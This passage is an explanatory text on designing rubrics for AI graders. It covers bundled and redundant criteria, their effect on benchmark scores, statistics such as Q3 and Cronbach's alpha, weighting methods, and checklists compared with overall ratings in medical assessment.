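*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) tested these predictions on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. The criteria use the phrases "at least one of the following" and "all of the following" so regularly that a program could find the bundles and extract their parts. Dixit and Hosseini divided each bundle's points equally among its parts, left the other criteria unchanged, and had the same AI grader mark the same answers with the original and revised rubrics. If the grader had only become stricter or more lenient the second time, scores on both kinds of bundle would have shifted in the same direction.

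In conversations with an "at least one of" bundle, splitting bundles into separate criteria lowered scores by 8.4 percentage points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote and graded the answers, and by 8.2 points for answers by GLM-5.2. In conversations with an "all of" bundle, splitting raised scores by 18.9 points. The program could extract the parts of 219 "at least one of" bundles. In 52 of these (24%), the answer met exactly one part, the case in which splitting lowers the score most.

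The effect also depended on the grader. When GPT-5.4 graded the same Flash-Lite answers, the loss was 15.9 points instead of 8.4. The rules for awarding points were identical, so the two graders must have given different verdicts. Regrading changes the questions as well as the points, so a grader might accept "at least one of the following" and then reject every part when grading them separately. Combining the separate verdicts under the original rule would show how much of the change came from such inconsistency and how much from partial credit.

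Over the whole benchmark the changes were smaller, because many conversations contain no bundle and the effects of the two kinds of bundle partly cancel out. Dixit and Hosseini had two common graders, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3 Flash, mark six models' answers to 512 conversations. Splitting every bundle lowered the models' scores by 1.7 to 2.9 points under Qwen and by 0.6 to 2.2 points under GLM. The models' ranking stayed the same under both graders, and none of the 15 gaps between pairs of models changed significantly. When they added a seventh model, which had answered only some of the conversations, two models that were 0.3 points apart changed places under one grader. So bundling barely affected the comparison between these models, although it could decide a very close comparison or whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark.

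The other two benchmarks gave different results:

| | HealthBench Professional | LiveMedBench | MentalHealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations or cases | 525 | 2,756 | 1,215 |
| Criteria | 1,135 | 16,702 | 5,262 |
| Penalties among "at least one of" bundles | 11% | 45% | 53% |
| Effect of splitting | Lower scores | Very small | Mostly higher scores |

On LiveMedBench, splitting "at least one of" bundles lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and splitting "all of" bundles raised them by about 0.6 points or less. Answers met exactly one part of an "at least one of" bundle only 10% to 11% of the time, so fewer answers could lose points when the bundle was split. Nearly half of those bundles were penalties, and splitting a penalty moves the score in the opposite direction. LiveMedBench also has about six criteria per case, compared with about two per conversation on HealthBench Professional,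 so each bundle usually counts for less. Some of the criteria that were split may not have been bundles, because LiveMedBench has no standard phrases to search for. When two AI models audited a sample of the splits, one approved 73% of them and the other approved 27%.

Splitting the bundled criteria in MentalHealthBench raised all four models' scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points when Qwen was the grader. When GLM was the grader, three models' scores rose by 0.2 to 1.8 points and the fourth's stayed almost the same. An increase is mathematically expected because more than half of the "at least one of" bundles were penalties. Developers therefore have to count bundled penalties separately to find out whether bundling has inflated a benchmark's scores.

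### AI detectors disagree about which criteria are faulty

Dixit and Hosseini also asked five AI models to look for bundling and seven other faults from a published taxonomy. The models labelled between 11.4% and 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria as bundled, with GPT-5.4 labelling the most. A majority of the models agreed that a criterion was bundled in only 11.3% of cases. For each type of fault, the average kappa between pairs of models was between 0.08 and 0.30. The models agreed much more when they graded answers (0.74 to 0.88) than when they looked for faults in the criteria.

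The detectors missed many bundles that a text search would find. Of the 643 MentalHealthBench criteria that contain the standard phrases, GLM-5.3 Flash labelled only 42 as bundled. The definition of the fault may partly explain this. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) defines a bundled criterion as one that combines independently scorable requirements with "no partial-credit rule or separable sub-scores". A detector could reasonably classify a criterion with an explicit "at least one of" as having a clear scoring rule and needing no repair.

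### When the author meant "all of"

Guides to rubric writing generally recommend splitting criteria that bundle several requirements. For example, *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tells its rubric-writing model that each criterion should test only one requirement. Dixit and Hosseini likewise advise benchmark authors to score bundled requirements separately and distribute the points among them.

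There is some evidence that finer criteria help, but it doesn't show whether separating bundled requirements does. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had a language model repeatedly break broad criteria into narrower ones. With the resulting rubrics, GPT-4o chose the better of two answers 73.3% of the time, compared with 66.8% using rubrics that a model had written in one step after seeing sample answers. The method also removed misleading and redundant criteria and adjusted the weights, and it split a criterion when more than two of eight sample answers met it, whether or not the criterion contained several requirements.

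The main objection to splitting a criterion is that its author may have meant to require every part. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to tell an adult to take 1 gram of paracetamol per dose, to wait at least four hours between doses, and to take no more than 4 grams a day. An answer that leaves out the daily limit allows six doses, or 6 grams, in 24 hours. Splitting the criterion into three equally weighted criteria would give this unsafe advice two-thirds of the points.

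The wording "at least one of" can also be deliberate. If a criterion accepts either calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department, an answer needs only one of them. If the criterion is split in two, an answer that gives only the better option gets half the points, and one that lists both gets all of them. A model trained on that rubric would learn to list every option, which is poor advice in an emergency.

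Dixit and Hosseini grant this objection. They write that their experiment shows that the scoring rule matters, "not that the original rule was wrong", and that clinicians would have to decide which scores better reflect quality. Their advice to split bundled requirements is therefore broader than their evidence supports. The opposite signs in their results confirm that the arithmetic works as expected, but the arithmetic is the same whether the criterion's author chose "all of" for a good reason or out of habit.

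In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting criteria as far as possible makes rubrics worse, and that each criterion should instead be "the smallest meaningful unit". Otherwise, they argue, training can reward answers that are confidently wrong but superficially similar to correct ones. They trained models successfully with rubrics written this way but did not compare them with fully split versions, so the principle rests on their reasoning and experience. The survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues also cites a 2026 study by Zhang in which splitting made it harder for graders to notice what an answer as a whole had left out.

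Partial credit is easier to justify in training than in a safety test. If a model has an even chance of meeting each of four parts, an "all of" criterion rewards only one answer in sixteen and gives the same zero to an answer that meets three parts as to one that meets none. The model gets little indication of what to improve. That may be acceptable for the paracetamol advice, but probably not for a request to include four useful background facts.

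### Split, keep together or use levels

The right form depends on what a partly successful answer is worth to the user.

| Value of meeting some of the parts | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each part is useful without the others | Separate criteria | Explains how a drug works; lists its side effects |
| Part of the advice is useless or unsafe | "All of" | Gives the dose, the interval and the daily limit |
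| One part is enough | "At least one of" | Recommends an ambulance or an emergency department |
| The value depends on the combination | Levels | Lists warning signs and says what to do about them |

Separate criteria can have different point values. If the side effects matter three times as much as the mechanism, a 4-point criterion can be split into 3 points for the side effects and 1 for the mechanism. Levels are necessary only when the value of one part depends on whether another is present. For the warning signs, an author might give 4 points for the signs with instructions, 1 point for the signs alone, and nothing for "get help if things get worse" without any signs. No pair of separate weights can produce those scores, because the instructions are worth 3 points with the signs and nothing without them. Each level needs its own description, since a bare scale from 0 to 4 would bring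 back the vagueness of "some" and "many".

An author can also ask for a verdict on each part and leave the combination to the scoring program. With the four verdicts $v_1$ to $v_4$ coded as 1 or 0, the program can calculate

$$\text{"all of"} = P \times v_1 v_2 v_3 v_4 \qquad \text{"at least one of"} = P \times \max(v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4)$$

Grading each part separately lets the developer see which part failed and change the rule for combining the parts without grading the answers again, but errors accumulate. Suppose a criterion has four parts, and the grader is right about each one 95% of the time, with independent errors. If the rule requires all four parts, an answer that meets them all gets the points only 81% of the time. If the rule requires at least one, an answer that meets none has a 19% chance of getting the points. A single verdict on the whole criterion could be more or less accurate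 than this, so the developer should compare both methods with human labels.

Whichever form the author chooses, an "all of" criterion can't distinguish harmful advice from missing advice. An answer that allows 6 grams of paracetamol a day gets zero, the same score as one that never mentions paracetamol. The rubric needs a separate penalty for the dangerous dose.

### Repairing criterion 3

The two questions in criterion 3 are useful for different reasons. How the parent took the temperature affects how far a doctor can trust the reading, and poor feeding can be a sign of serious illness. Each answer helps without the other, so the criterion should become two:

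- "Asks how the temperature was taken" (1 point)
- "Asks whether the baby is feeding" (3 points)

The weights rest on the assumption that feeding matters more for a baby whose temperature is already known to be high, which a physician should check. The table shows the total score of a reply that sends the baby to an emergency department and meets the other four criteria, which are worth 16 points.

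| Questions in the reply | Grader requires both | Grader accepts either | Equal split | Split 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Temperature only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Feeding only | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the original wording, a reply that asks only about feeding can score 0.80 or 1.00, depending on how the grader reads "and". Either split removes that difference. But a reply that tells the parent to take the baby to hospital at once, without asking any questions, still loses 4 points, although the baby needs prompt assessment whatever the parent answers. If the physicians consider that reply complete, they should make the questions optional or remove them.

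## Redundant criteria

Criteria 4 and 5 in the fever rubric give two verdicts on one requirement, which is the opposite fault to bundling several requirements under one verdict. The sentence "Take the baby to an emergency department at once" meets both "Tells the parent to seek care now" and "Directs the family to urgent medical help". It therefore earns 8 of the rubric's 20 points, although the author gave each criterion only 4. Redundant criteria can also make a score look more precise than it is.

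### A weight that nobody chose

The author gave 4 points to the questions in criterion 3 and 4 points to each version of the urgent advice, so the advice counts twice as much as the questions. A physician could reasonably decide that the advice deserves 40% of the score, but nobody made that decision here. Grading mistakes also count twice, so the reply loses 8 points if the grader overlooks the sentence about the emergency department.

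Overlap can also change which answer wins. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to a question about longer hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks, while the other makes a recommendation that satisfies three overlapping criteria. When the criteria have equal weights, the second answer scores higher, even though it is less informative.

Designers sometimes repeat items on purpose. The LS/CMI is a checklist of 43 yes-or-no items that officers use to assess the risk that an offender will reoffend. It has separate items for at least one past conviction, at least two, and three or more, so someone with three convictions gets three points. Giguère and Bourassa (2023) interpret this as a way to give certain risk factors more weight. In *Do the Redundant and Locally Dependent Items of the LS/CMI Contribute*, they argue that duplicating information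 for this purpose is hard to justify when item response models can do the weighting.

### Local independence and Q3

The item response models described earlier assume local independence, so verdicts should be unrelated among equally good answers. For two criteria with verdicts $v_1$ and $v_2$, and an answer of quality $\theta$, this means

$$P(v_1 = 1,\, v_2 = 1 \mid \theta) = P(v_1 = 1 \mid \theta)\, P(v_2 = 1 \mid \theta)$$

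Suppose 80% of average replies meet criterion 4 and 80% meet criterion 5. Under local independence, 64% would meet both. Since the two criteria require the same thing, the real share would be close to 80%.

An ordinary correlation between verdicts doesn't reveal this problem, because good answers tend to meet more criteria of every kind. Suppose weak answers meet each of two criteria 12% of the time, good answers meet each 88% of the time, and the criteria have no other connection. In a batch with equal numbers of weak and good answers, the verdicts on the two criteria correlate at 0.58, even though the correlation within each group is zero.

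The psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced a statistic in 1984, Q3, that takes quality into account. A researcher calculates it in three steps:

1. Fit an item response model to the verdicts and estimate the quality of each answer.
2. Subtract the predicted probability of "met" from each verdict. If the prediction was 0.8, the remainder (the residual) is 0.2 for "met" and −0.8 for "not met".
3. Correlate the residuals of the two criteria across all the answers.

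If $n$ criteria are locally independent, the expected Q3 for each pair is about $-1/(n-1)$, not zero. The model estimates an answer's quality from the same verdicts, so an answer that does better than predicted on one criterion must do somewhat worse on the others. The expected Q3 is −0.10 for a rubric with 11 criteria and −0.25 for one with five, so a fixed cut-off such as 0.2 misses more dependent pairs in short rubrics. *Critical Values for Yen’s Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) found no single critical value that suits every test, but its simulations support flagging pairs whose Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average for all pairs.

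A high Q3 does not show what caused it. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version*, a study of a nicotine-dependence checklist, gives two possible causes. People's answer to one item may affect their answer to the other, or the two items may share a second, unintended subject. *The Effects of Local Item Dependence on Estimates of Ability* adds rater effects. An AI grader that misreads one sentence may get two criteria wrong, and when a grader marks several criteria in one request, one verdict may influence the next.

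Researchers sometimes keep flagged items after reading them. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning*, which describes a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer, reports that the Q3 between numbness at rest and numbness during activity was 0.70 above the average. The researchers judged the two items to be related but distinct, which is a good reason to ask both questions. But the answers still aren't independent, so a model that treats them as separate evidence will be overconfident.

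In the earlier example, ten sharp criteria gave a standard error of 0.32 for an average answer. If those criteria are really five pairs of exact duplicates, they contain half as much information. The correct standard error is then 0.45, but the software would still report 0.32.

Q3 needs a lot of data. With 15 graded answers, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.27, larger than the 0.2 threshold for flagging a pair. With 400 answers, the standard error is 0.05. Developers can therefore use Q3 for criteria that recur across many prompts, but seldom for criteria that apply to only one. The results of Yazdani and colleagues suggest that similar wording is a useful warning sign of redundancy in these single-prompt criteria.

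### High reliability from narrow criteria

Many researchers report coefficient alpha, which Lee Cronbach popularised in 1951, as a measure of a test's reliability. The standardized version depends only on the number of criteria, $k$, and the average correlation between them, $r$:

$$\alpha = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The formula for standardized Cronbach's alpha is the Spearman–Brown formula with criteria in place of graders. It is different from Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement. Four criteria with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63. If an author replaces them with four near-duplicates that correlate at 0.6, alpha rises to 2.4 / 2.8, or 0.86. It would take 14 criteria with an average correlation of 0.3 to reach the same alpha.

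The near-duplicates cover less of what makes an answer good. Suppose that every criterion, old or new, correlates at 0.5 with the actual quality of the answers. The correlation between the total score and quality is then

$$\frac{0.5\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)r}}$$

| Four criteria | Average correlation | Alpha | Correlation of total score with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different aspects of the answer | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
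| Near-duplicates | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Jane Loevinger discussed this conflict in *The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory* (1954). Past a certain point, making a test's items more alike raises its reliability but lowers its validity. In the extreme case, all the items correlate perfectly, and the whole test provides no more information than one of its items. This is a paradox because low reliability weakens, or attenuates, a test's correlation with anything else, so one would expect more reliable tests to be more valid.

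Raymond Cattell used the term "bloated specific" for a narrow trait that looks like a broad one because a test contains many versions of the same question. Gregory Boyle therefore argued in *Does Item Homogeneity Indicate Internal Consistency or Item Redundancy in Psychometric Scales?* (1991) that a very high alpha may be a sign of redundancy, and that items should correlate only moderately if a scale is to cover a broad subject.

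Giguère and Bourassa tested what redundant items contribute in practice, using LS/CMI records for 15,961 men in Quebec sentenced to less than two years. They looked for pairs of items that correlated at 0.7 or more and whose residuals were still strongly correlated after fitting a Rasch model. One pair had a correlation of 0.98 before the model was fitted and 0.97 after. They then removed seven redundant items.

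| | All 43 items | 36 items |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.902 | 0.877 |
| Prediction of reoffending within two years (AUC) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen man who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not. It stayed the same to two decimal places when the seven items were removed, so they added almost nothing to the prediction. They also had little effect on alpha. By the Spearman–Brown formula, removing any seven average items would have lowered alpha to about 0.885, so redundancy accounts for only about 0.01 of the original value. In a long checklist, a few duplicates waste time but don't distort alpha much. They matter more in a rubric with five or ten criteria.

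### When repetition helps

Test designers often repeat a question in different words because the random errors partly cancel out. A rubric could likewise assign 8 points to a requirement through one criterion or through two near-duplicates worth 4 points each. If the grader has a 10% chance on each criterion of wrongly failing a reply that meets the requirement, the reply loses 0.8 points on average either way. With one criterion, the standard deviation of its points is 2.4. With two, it falls to 1.7 if the errors are independent, but stays at 2.4 if the grader always makes the same mistake on both.

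The source of the error determines which of these is more realistic. A grader might think that a phone call to a nurse doesn't count as "urgent medical help" but does count as "seeking care", so the second wording would reduce the effect of the mistake. If the grader misses the relevant sentence, both verdicts will be wrong. Random errors seem to be the smaller problem for AI graders, whose verdicts seldom change between repeat runs.

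Repetition can also be a reason to give a criterion more weight. If several experts independently write a criterion about urgent care, it is probably important, and merging their criteria into one discards that evidence. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to rubrics written by a language model. The model writes criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and gives each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The method pools the criteria and removes only word-for-word duplicates. Fu and colleagues add that asking a model to merge similar criteria could introduce the model's own bias, because it would have to judge which ones are redundant.

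They tested this by having a model merge overlapping criteria and delete conflicting ones. The table shows how often the grader chose the right answer on two benchmarks, for three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| Model | RewardBench-2, merged | RewardBench-2, unmerged | JudgeBench, merged | JudgeBench, unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 46.2% | 51.2% | 47.1% | 55.1% |
| 7B | 52.7% | 59.2% | 43.7% | 56.9% |
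| 32B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 57.1% | 65.1% |

Merging also lowered accuracy by more than 12 points for two GPT-OSS models. This is evidence against automatic merging, but it doesn't show that near-duplicates are useful, because the same step deleted conflicting criteria, some of which may have been valuable. Ties may also have lowered accuracy, since a shorter rubric produces more of them. They seem to have counted as errors, because JudgeBench graders choose the better of two answers and an accuracy of 43.7% is worse than guessing.

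Another of their experiments suggests that variety helps more than repetition. With the 3B model, writing the rubric five times in a single generic role raised accuracy from 40.3% to 43.9% on RewardBench-2 and from 40.9% to 45.1% on JudgeBench. Using five different roles raised it to 51.2% and 55.1%, respectively. But the roles are less independent than five human experts, because one model plays all of them and sees the same sample answer each time. If all five roles produce a criterion about clear formatting, their agreement may reflect the model's habits more than the importance of formatting.

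### Giving correlated criteria less weight

A developer can keep overlapping criteria and reduce their weight. Shen and colleagues derive such weights for choosing the better of two answers. In their analysis, each criterion votes for one of the answers. Let $\mathbf{w}$ be the list of weights, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average lean of each criterion towards the better answer, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of variances and covariances of the criteria's errors. The chance of choosing the wrong answer has an upper limit that falls as this ratio rises:

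$$\Xi = \frac{(\mathbf{w}^\top \boldsymbol{\mu})^2}{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}}$$

The numerator grows when useful criteria get more weight, and the denominator grows when criteria with shared errors get more weight. If all the criteria are equally useful, the formula for the effective size of a panel of graders also applies to criteria. When their errors correlate at 0.3, ten criteria are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to 3.0.

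The best weights depend on $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, which a developer can't calculate without knowing which answers are better. Shen and colleagues therefore use weights that need no labels, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones:

$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

This transformation, called whitening, removes the correlations and then weights the resulting dimensions equally. It reduces double counting but doesn't eliminate it. Two exact duplicates together get 1.41 (the square root of 2) times the weight of a single criterion, compared with twice the weight if all criteria count equally.

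Shen and colleagues compared their weights with equal weights and with weights that a language model assigned. The table shows the accuracy of two graders on JudgeBench and on PPE, a collection of human preferences.

| Grader and benchmark | Equal weights | Assigned by a model | Correlation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
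| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

The paper's weighting beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 points and model-assigned weights by about one point, which is only three or four of JudgeBench's 350 pairs. The headline gain of 17.7 points is measured between the whole method and a grader with no rubric, so most of it comes from better criteria.

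Correlation-aware weights helped most when the method searched longer for new criteria. It normally stops after rejecting 15 proposals. When Shen and colleagues raised this limit to 20, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with correlation-aware ones. A likely reason is that the extra criteria overlapped with the existing ones.

However, the theory requires the correlations between the criteria's errors, and the method estimates them from the raw verdicts. Raw verdicts also correlate when the criteria are good measures of quality, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.58, so the method can take weight away from the most informative criteria.

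### Weighting by importance

Yang and colleagues instead have a language model decide which criteria matter most. The model compares every pair of criteria twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it prefers criterion $i$ to criterion $j$ both times, the entry $a_{ij}$ in a table of comparisons is a fixed number $c$ greater than 1, and $a_{ji}$ is $1/c$. If the model changes its mind or considers them equal, both entries are 1. The weights are the solution of

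$$A\mathbf{w} = \lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}$$

where $A$ is the table and $\lambda_{\max}$ its largest eigenvalue. For example, if $c$ is 2 and the model prefers one criterion to two others that it considers equal, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

Comparisons can contradict each other. A model might rank urgency above clarity, clarity above tone, and tone above urgency. Yang and colleagues measure inconsistency among $K$ criteria with an index that the mathematician Thomas Saaty proposed in 1977:

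$$\text{CI} = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - K}{K - 1}$$

The index is zero when the comparisons are perfectly consistent. The method divides the index by its average for random tables of the same size. If the result is too high, the model repeats the comparisons after seeing its earlier reasons, and the method keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

Yang and colleagues tested eight weighting methods and equal weights on six benchmarks, using the same criteria and verdicts for every method. The table gives the accuracy for three.

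| Benchmark | Equal weights | Correlation-aware | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Importance weighting was the most accurate method on all six benchmarks. Its largest gain over equal weights was 4.2 percentage points, reported as a relative improvement of 5.79%. Asking a model for all the weights at once changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction. The researchers chose $c$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have favoured their method. Its lead over correlation-aware weights was as small as 0.2 points. Importance weighting also requires many comparisons, with 380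 per prompt for 20 criteria. Yang and colleagues warn that in fields such as medicine the model may lack the knowledge to judge importance.

These gains don't show that the method corrects for overlap. It compares criteria one pair at a time, so two copies of an important criterion can both get a high weight. Suppose a model considers criteria 4 and 5 equally important and prefers each of them to the other three criteria in the fever rubric. The table shows their combined share of the weight, ignoring the original points and assuming that their verdicts have a correlation of 0.8 and that no other pairs correlate.

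| Method | Combined weight of criteria 4 and 5 |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40% |
| Correlation-aware weights | 33% |
| Importance weights ($c = 2$) | 57% |
| Merging them, then equal weights | 25% |

Urgent advice may well deserve 57% of the score, but its weight should depend on its importance rather than, as here, on how many times the author wrote it down.

### Which criteria to merge

Criteria can correlate for three reasons, and only two of them are grounds for merging.

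| Reason | Example | Correlation among equally good answers | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | "Tells the parent to seek care now"; "Directs the family to urgent medical help" | High | Yes |
| Shared cause | "Recommends a hospital"; "Says that the baby needs care today" | High | Yes, often with levels |
| General quality | "Asks whether the baby is feeding"; "Explains why fever is serious at this age" | Near zero | No |

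The criteria for recommending a hospital and for recommending care today differ in meaning, but "Take the baby to an emergency department at once" meets both. A single criterion with levels could give some credit for recommending care today and more for recommending a hospital. The criteria about feeding and the seriousness of fever correlate only because a careful reply is likely to cover both. Each still adds evidence about the reply, and merging them would create a bundled criterion.

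### Repairing criteria 4 and 5

Fixing a criterion's wording can reveal that it duplicates others. The version of criterion 1 that matched the physicians' verdicts was "Tells the parent to get medical help now, by phone or in person". With that wording, criteria 1, 4 and 5 all measure the same thing, and together they are worth 13 of the 20 points. A developer can replace them with one criterion but then has to decide how many points to give it. The table compares three choices, with criteria 2 and 3 unchanged.

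| Reply | 13 points | 8 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the baby to an emergency department and asks no questions | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Asks both questions but gives no advice about getting care | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

If the merged criterion is worth only the 4 points from criterion 4, the two replies tie, even though only one urgently advises taking the baby to a doctor. The duplicate criteria accidentally gave that advice a high weight, and the physicians may decide to keep most of that weight.

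## Checklists compared with overall ratings

The repaired fever rubric is still a checklist of small questions. A developer could instead ask for one overall rating of the reply, say from 1 to 5. Many people expect a checklist to be more reliable because it leaves less to the grader's judgment. Mahmoud (2023) writes in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* that yes-or-no checklists in medical exams "might produce more reliable, valid, objective and therefore unbiased results".

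A statistical argument also supports the belief. If a single yes-or-no verdict has a reliability of 0.20, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the total of ten such verdicts a reliability of 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. But the formula assumes that the errors in the verdicts are independent, and a rater who likes a performance may be too generous on all ten.

### Evidence from clinical examinations

Medical educators have compared checklists with global rating scales, on which an examiner rates the whole performance or a few broad aspects of it. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies that used both formats to assess trainees in simulated tasks such as surgery and resuscitation. The studies included 1,819 trainees in total. The checklists had 19 items on average, and the rating scales had six. The table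 shows the pooled reliabilities, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Consistency between | Checklists | Global rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.81 (0.75 to 0.85) | 0.78 (0.71 to 0.83) |
| Items | 0.66 (0 to 0.84) | 0.92 (0.84 to 0.95) |
| Stations | 0.69 (0.56 to 0.77) | 0.80 (0.73 to 0.85) |

Raters agreed about equally well with either format. The review therefore supports neither the belief in checklists nor the view, common among medical educators, that their objectivity is an illusion. The rating scales were more consistent between items. Given the average number of items in each format, the two consistency coefficients correspond to a correlation between items of roughly 0.66 for rating scales and 0.09 for checklists. The rating scales may have measured one general skill, or a good first impression may have raised all six ratings.

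The same rater completed both forms in 39 of the 45 studies, so ticking the checklist may have influenced the overall rating. *The risks of thoroughness* (Cunnington, Neville and Norman, 1996) avoided this problem by using separate groups. In an exam with eight stations, examiners assessed 39 medical students with detailed checklists and 57 others with a single rating per station. The two formats were equally reliable between raters and between stations.

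These averages conceal large differences between individual studies:

- Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, had eight raters watch videos of 22 doctors treating a simulated emergency.
- Marinescu, Roche and colleagues (2026), in *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, had two assessors score ten surgeons operating on a synthetic chest.
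- Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, had two experts score ten ultrasound examinations of the heart.
- Bugaj, Nikendei and colleagues (2018), in *Ready to run the wards?*, had two assessors score 24 final-year medical students on four tasks.

The studies used different coefficients, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

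| Task | Study | Checklist | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | Dankbaar and colleagues | 0.30 (correct), 0.39 (timely) | 0.50 |
| Surgical simulation | Marinescu and colleagues | 0.575 | 0.820 |
| Heart ultrasound | Nielsen and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Taking a history | Bugaj and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Physical examination | Bugaj and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Presenting a case | Bugaj and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.64 |
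| Inserting a drip | Bugaj and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The checklist in the emergency course covered critical decisions, such as supplying oxygen, and the rater marked whether each was correct and timely. The raters came from different specialties and told the researchers they disagreed about which items were relevant. Only a three-item communication scale, at 0.27, was less reliable than the checklist. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that rating scales should replace checklists, but Ilgen and colleagues' pooled results don't support such a general rule.

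The surgical study compared only five experts with five novices, too few to support a firm conclusion. Experts scored slightly higher than novices on the checklist (10.0 against 9.4 points), and the gap was wider on the rating scale (23.5 against 18.9). Neither difference was statistically significant.

The ultrasound checklist was much more reliable than the overall rating, but the experts graded each image on several five-point scales rather than answering yes-or-no questions, and a missing image scored zero. When Nielsen and colleagues used the average grade instead of the total, reliability fell from 0.95 to 0.66, close to the figure for the overall rating. Much of the checklist's advantage therefore probably came from counting the images, which leaves little room for disagreement.

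Bugaj and colleagues found that agreement between assessors depended more on the task than on the format. Whether they used a checklist or an overall rating, assessors agreed well about inserting a drip, which has visible steps in a fixed order, and much less about how students took a history.

### Rewarding thoroughness

Reliability aside, a checklist may rank less skilled people above more skilled ones. In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Brian Hodges and colleagues had 42 people (medical students, trainee family doctors and experienced family doctors) interview actors playing psychiatric patients. The experienced doctors got the highest overall ratings but the lowest checklist scores.

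An expert may recognise a likely diagnosis early and ask only the questions that could confirm it or rule it out. A novice who doesn't know which questions matter works through all of them. If a checklist has 20 questions, an expert who reaches the right diagnosis after asking eight of them scores 40%, while a novice who asks 18 and gets the diagnosis wrong scores 90%. The checklist gives credit for each question asked, regardless of whether it was worth asking at that point.

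This doesn't happen with every checklist. In 2019 Wood and Pugh compared the two formats across 27 exam stations for doctors in their first to fourth years of specialist training. There was only one station where rating-scale scores rose with training and checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally. However, the study didn't include experienced practitioners, the group that had done badly on Hodges's checklists.

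Checklist writers can reduce the problem by including only actions that an expert would also take. But *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* reports that doctors who write checklists often disagree about what to include and how much each item should count. A checklist therefore still depends on subjective judgment, but its writer makes some of the judgments in advance and every examiner then applies them.

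AI-written answers are especially likely to benefit from rewards for thoroughness, because a language model can easily add another paragraph. If a rubric has only positive criteria, extra material can raise the score but never lower it. The physicians who met only about ten of 30 criteria in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark may have left out some of the rest on purpose. Penalties for irrelevant or excessive content help, but deciding whether an answer is too long requires an overall judgment.

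### Overall and separate ratings by AI graders

Huynh and colleagues compared the two formats for AI graders on two tasks. The first task was scoring one set of persuasive school essays and two sets about a passage the students had read. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and other people had later scored separate qualities, such as organisation and word choice. The second task was judging how well five language models had followed 50 instructions. Three experts had rated each answer from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about the instruction's separate requirements.

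The graders were two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave either an overall rating or a verdict on each criterion, with the criteria in separate requests or all in one. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the graders agreed with people. Across all pairs of answers, tau compares how often the grader and the people ordered a pair the same way with how often they ordered it in opposite ways. It is 1 if the orders always match and 0 if they are unrelated.

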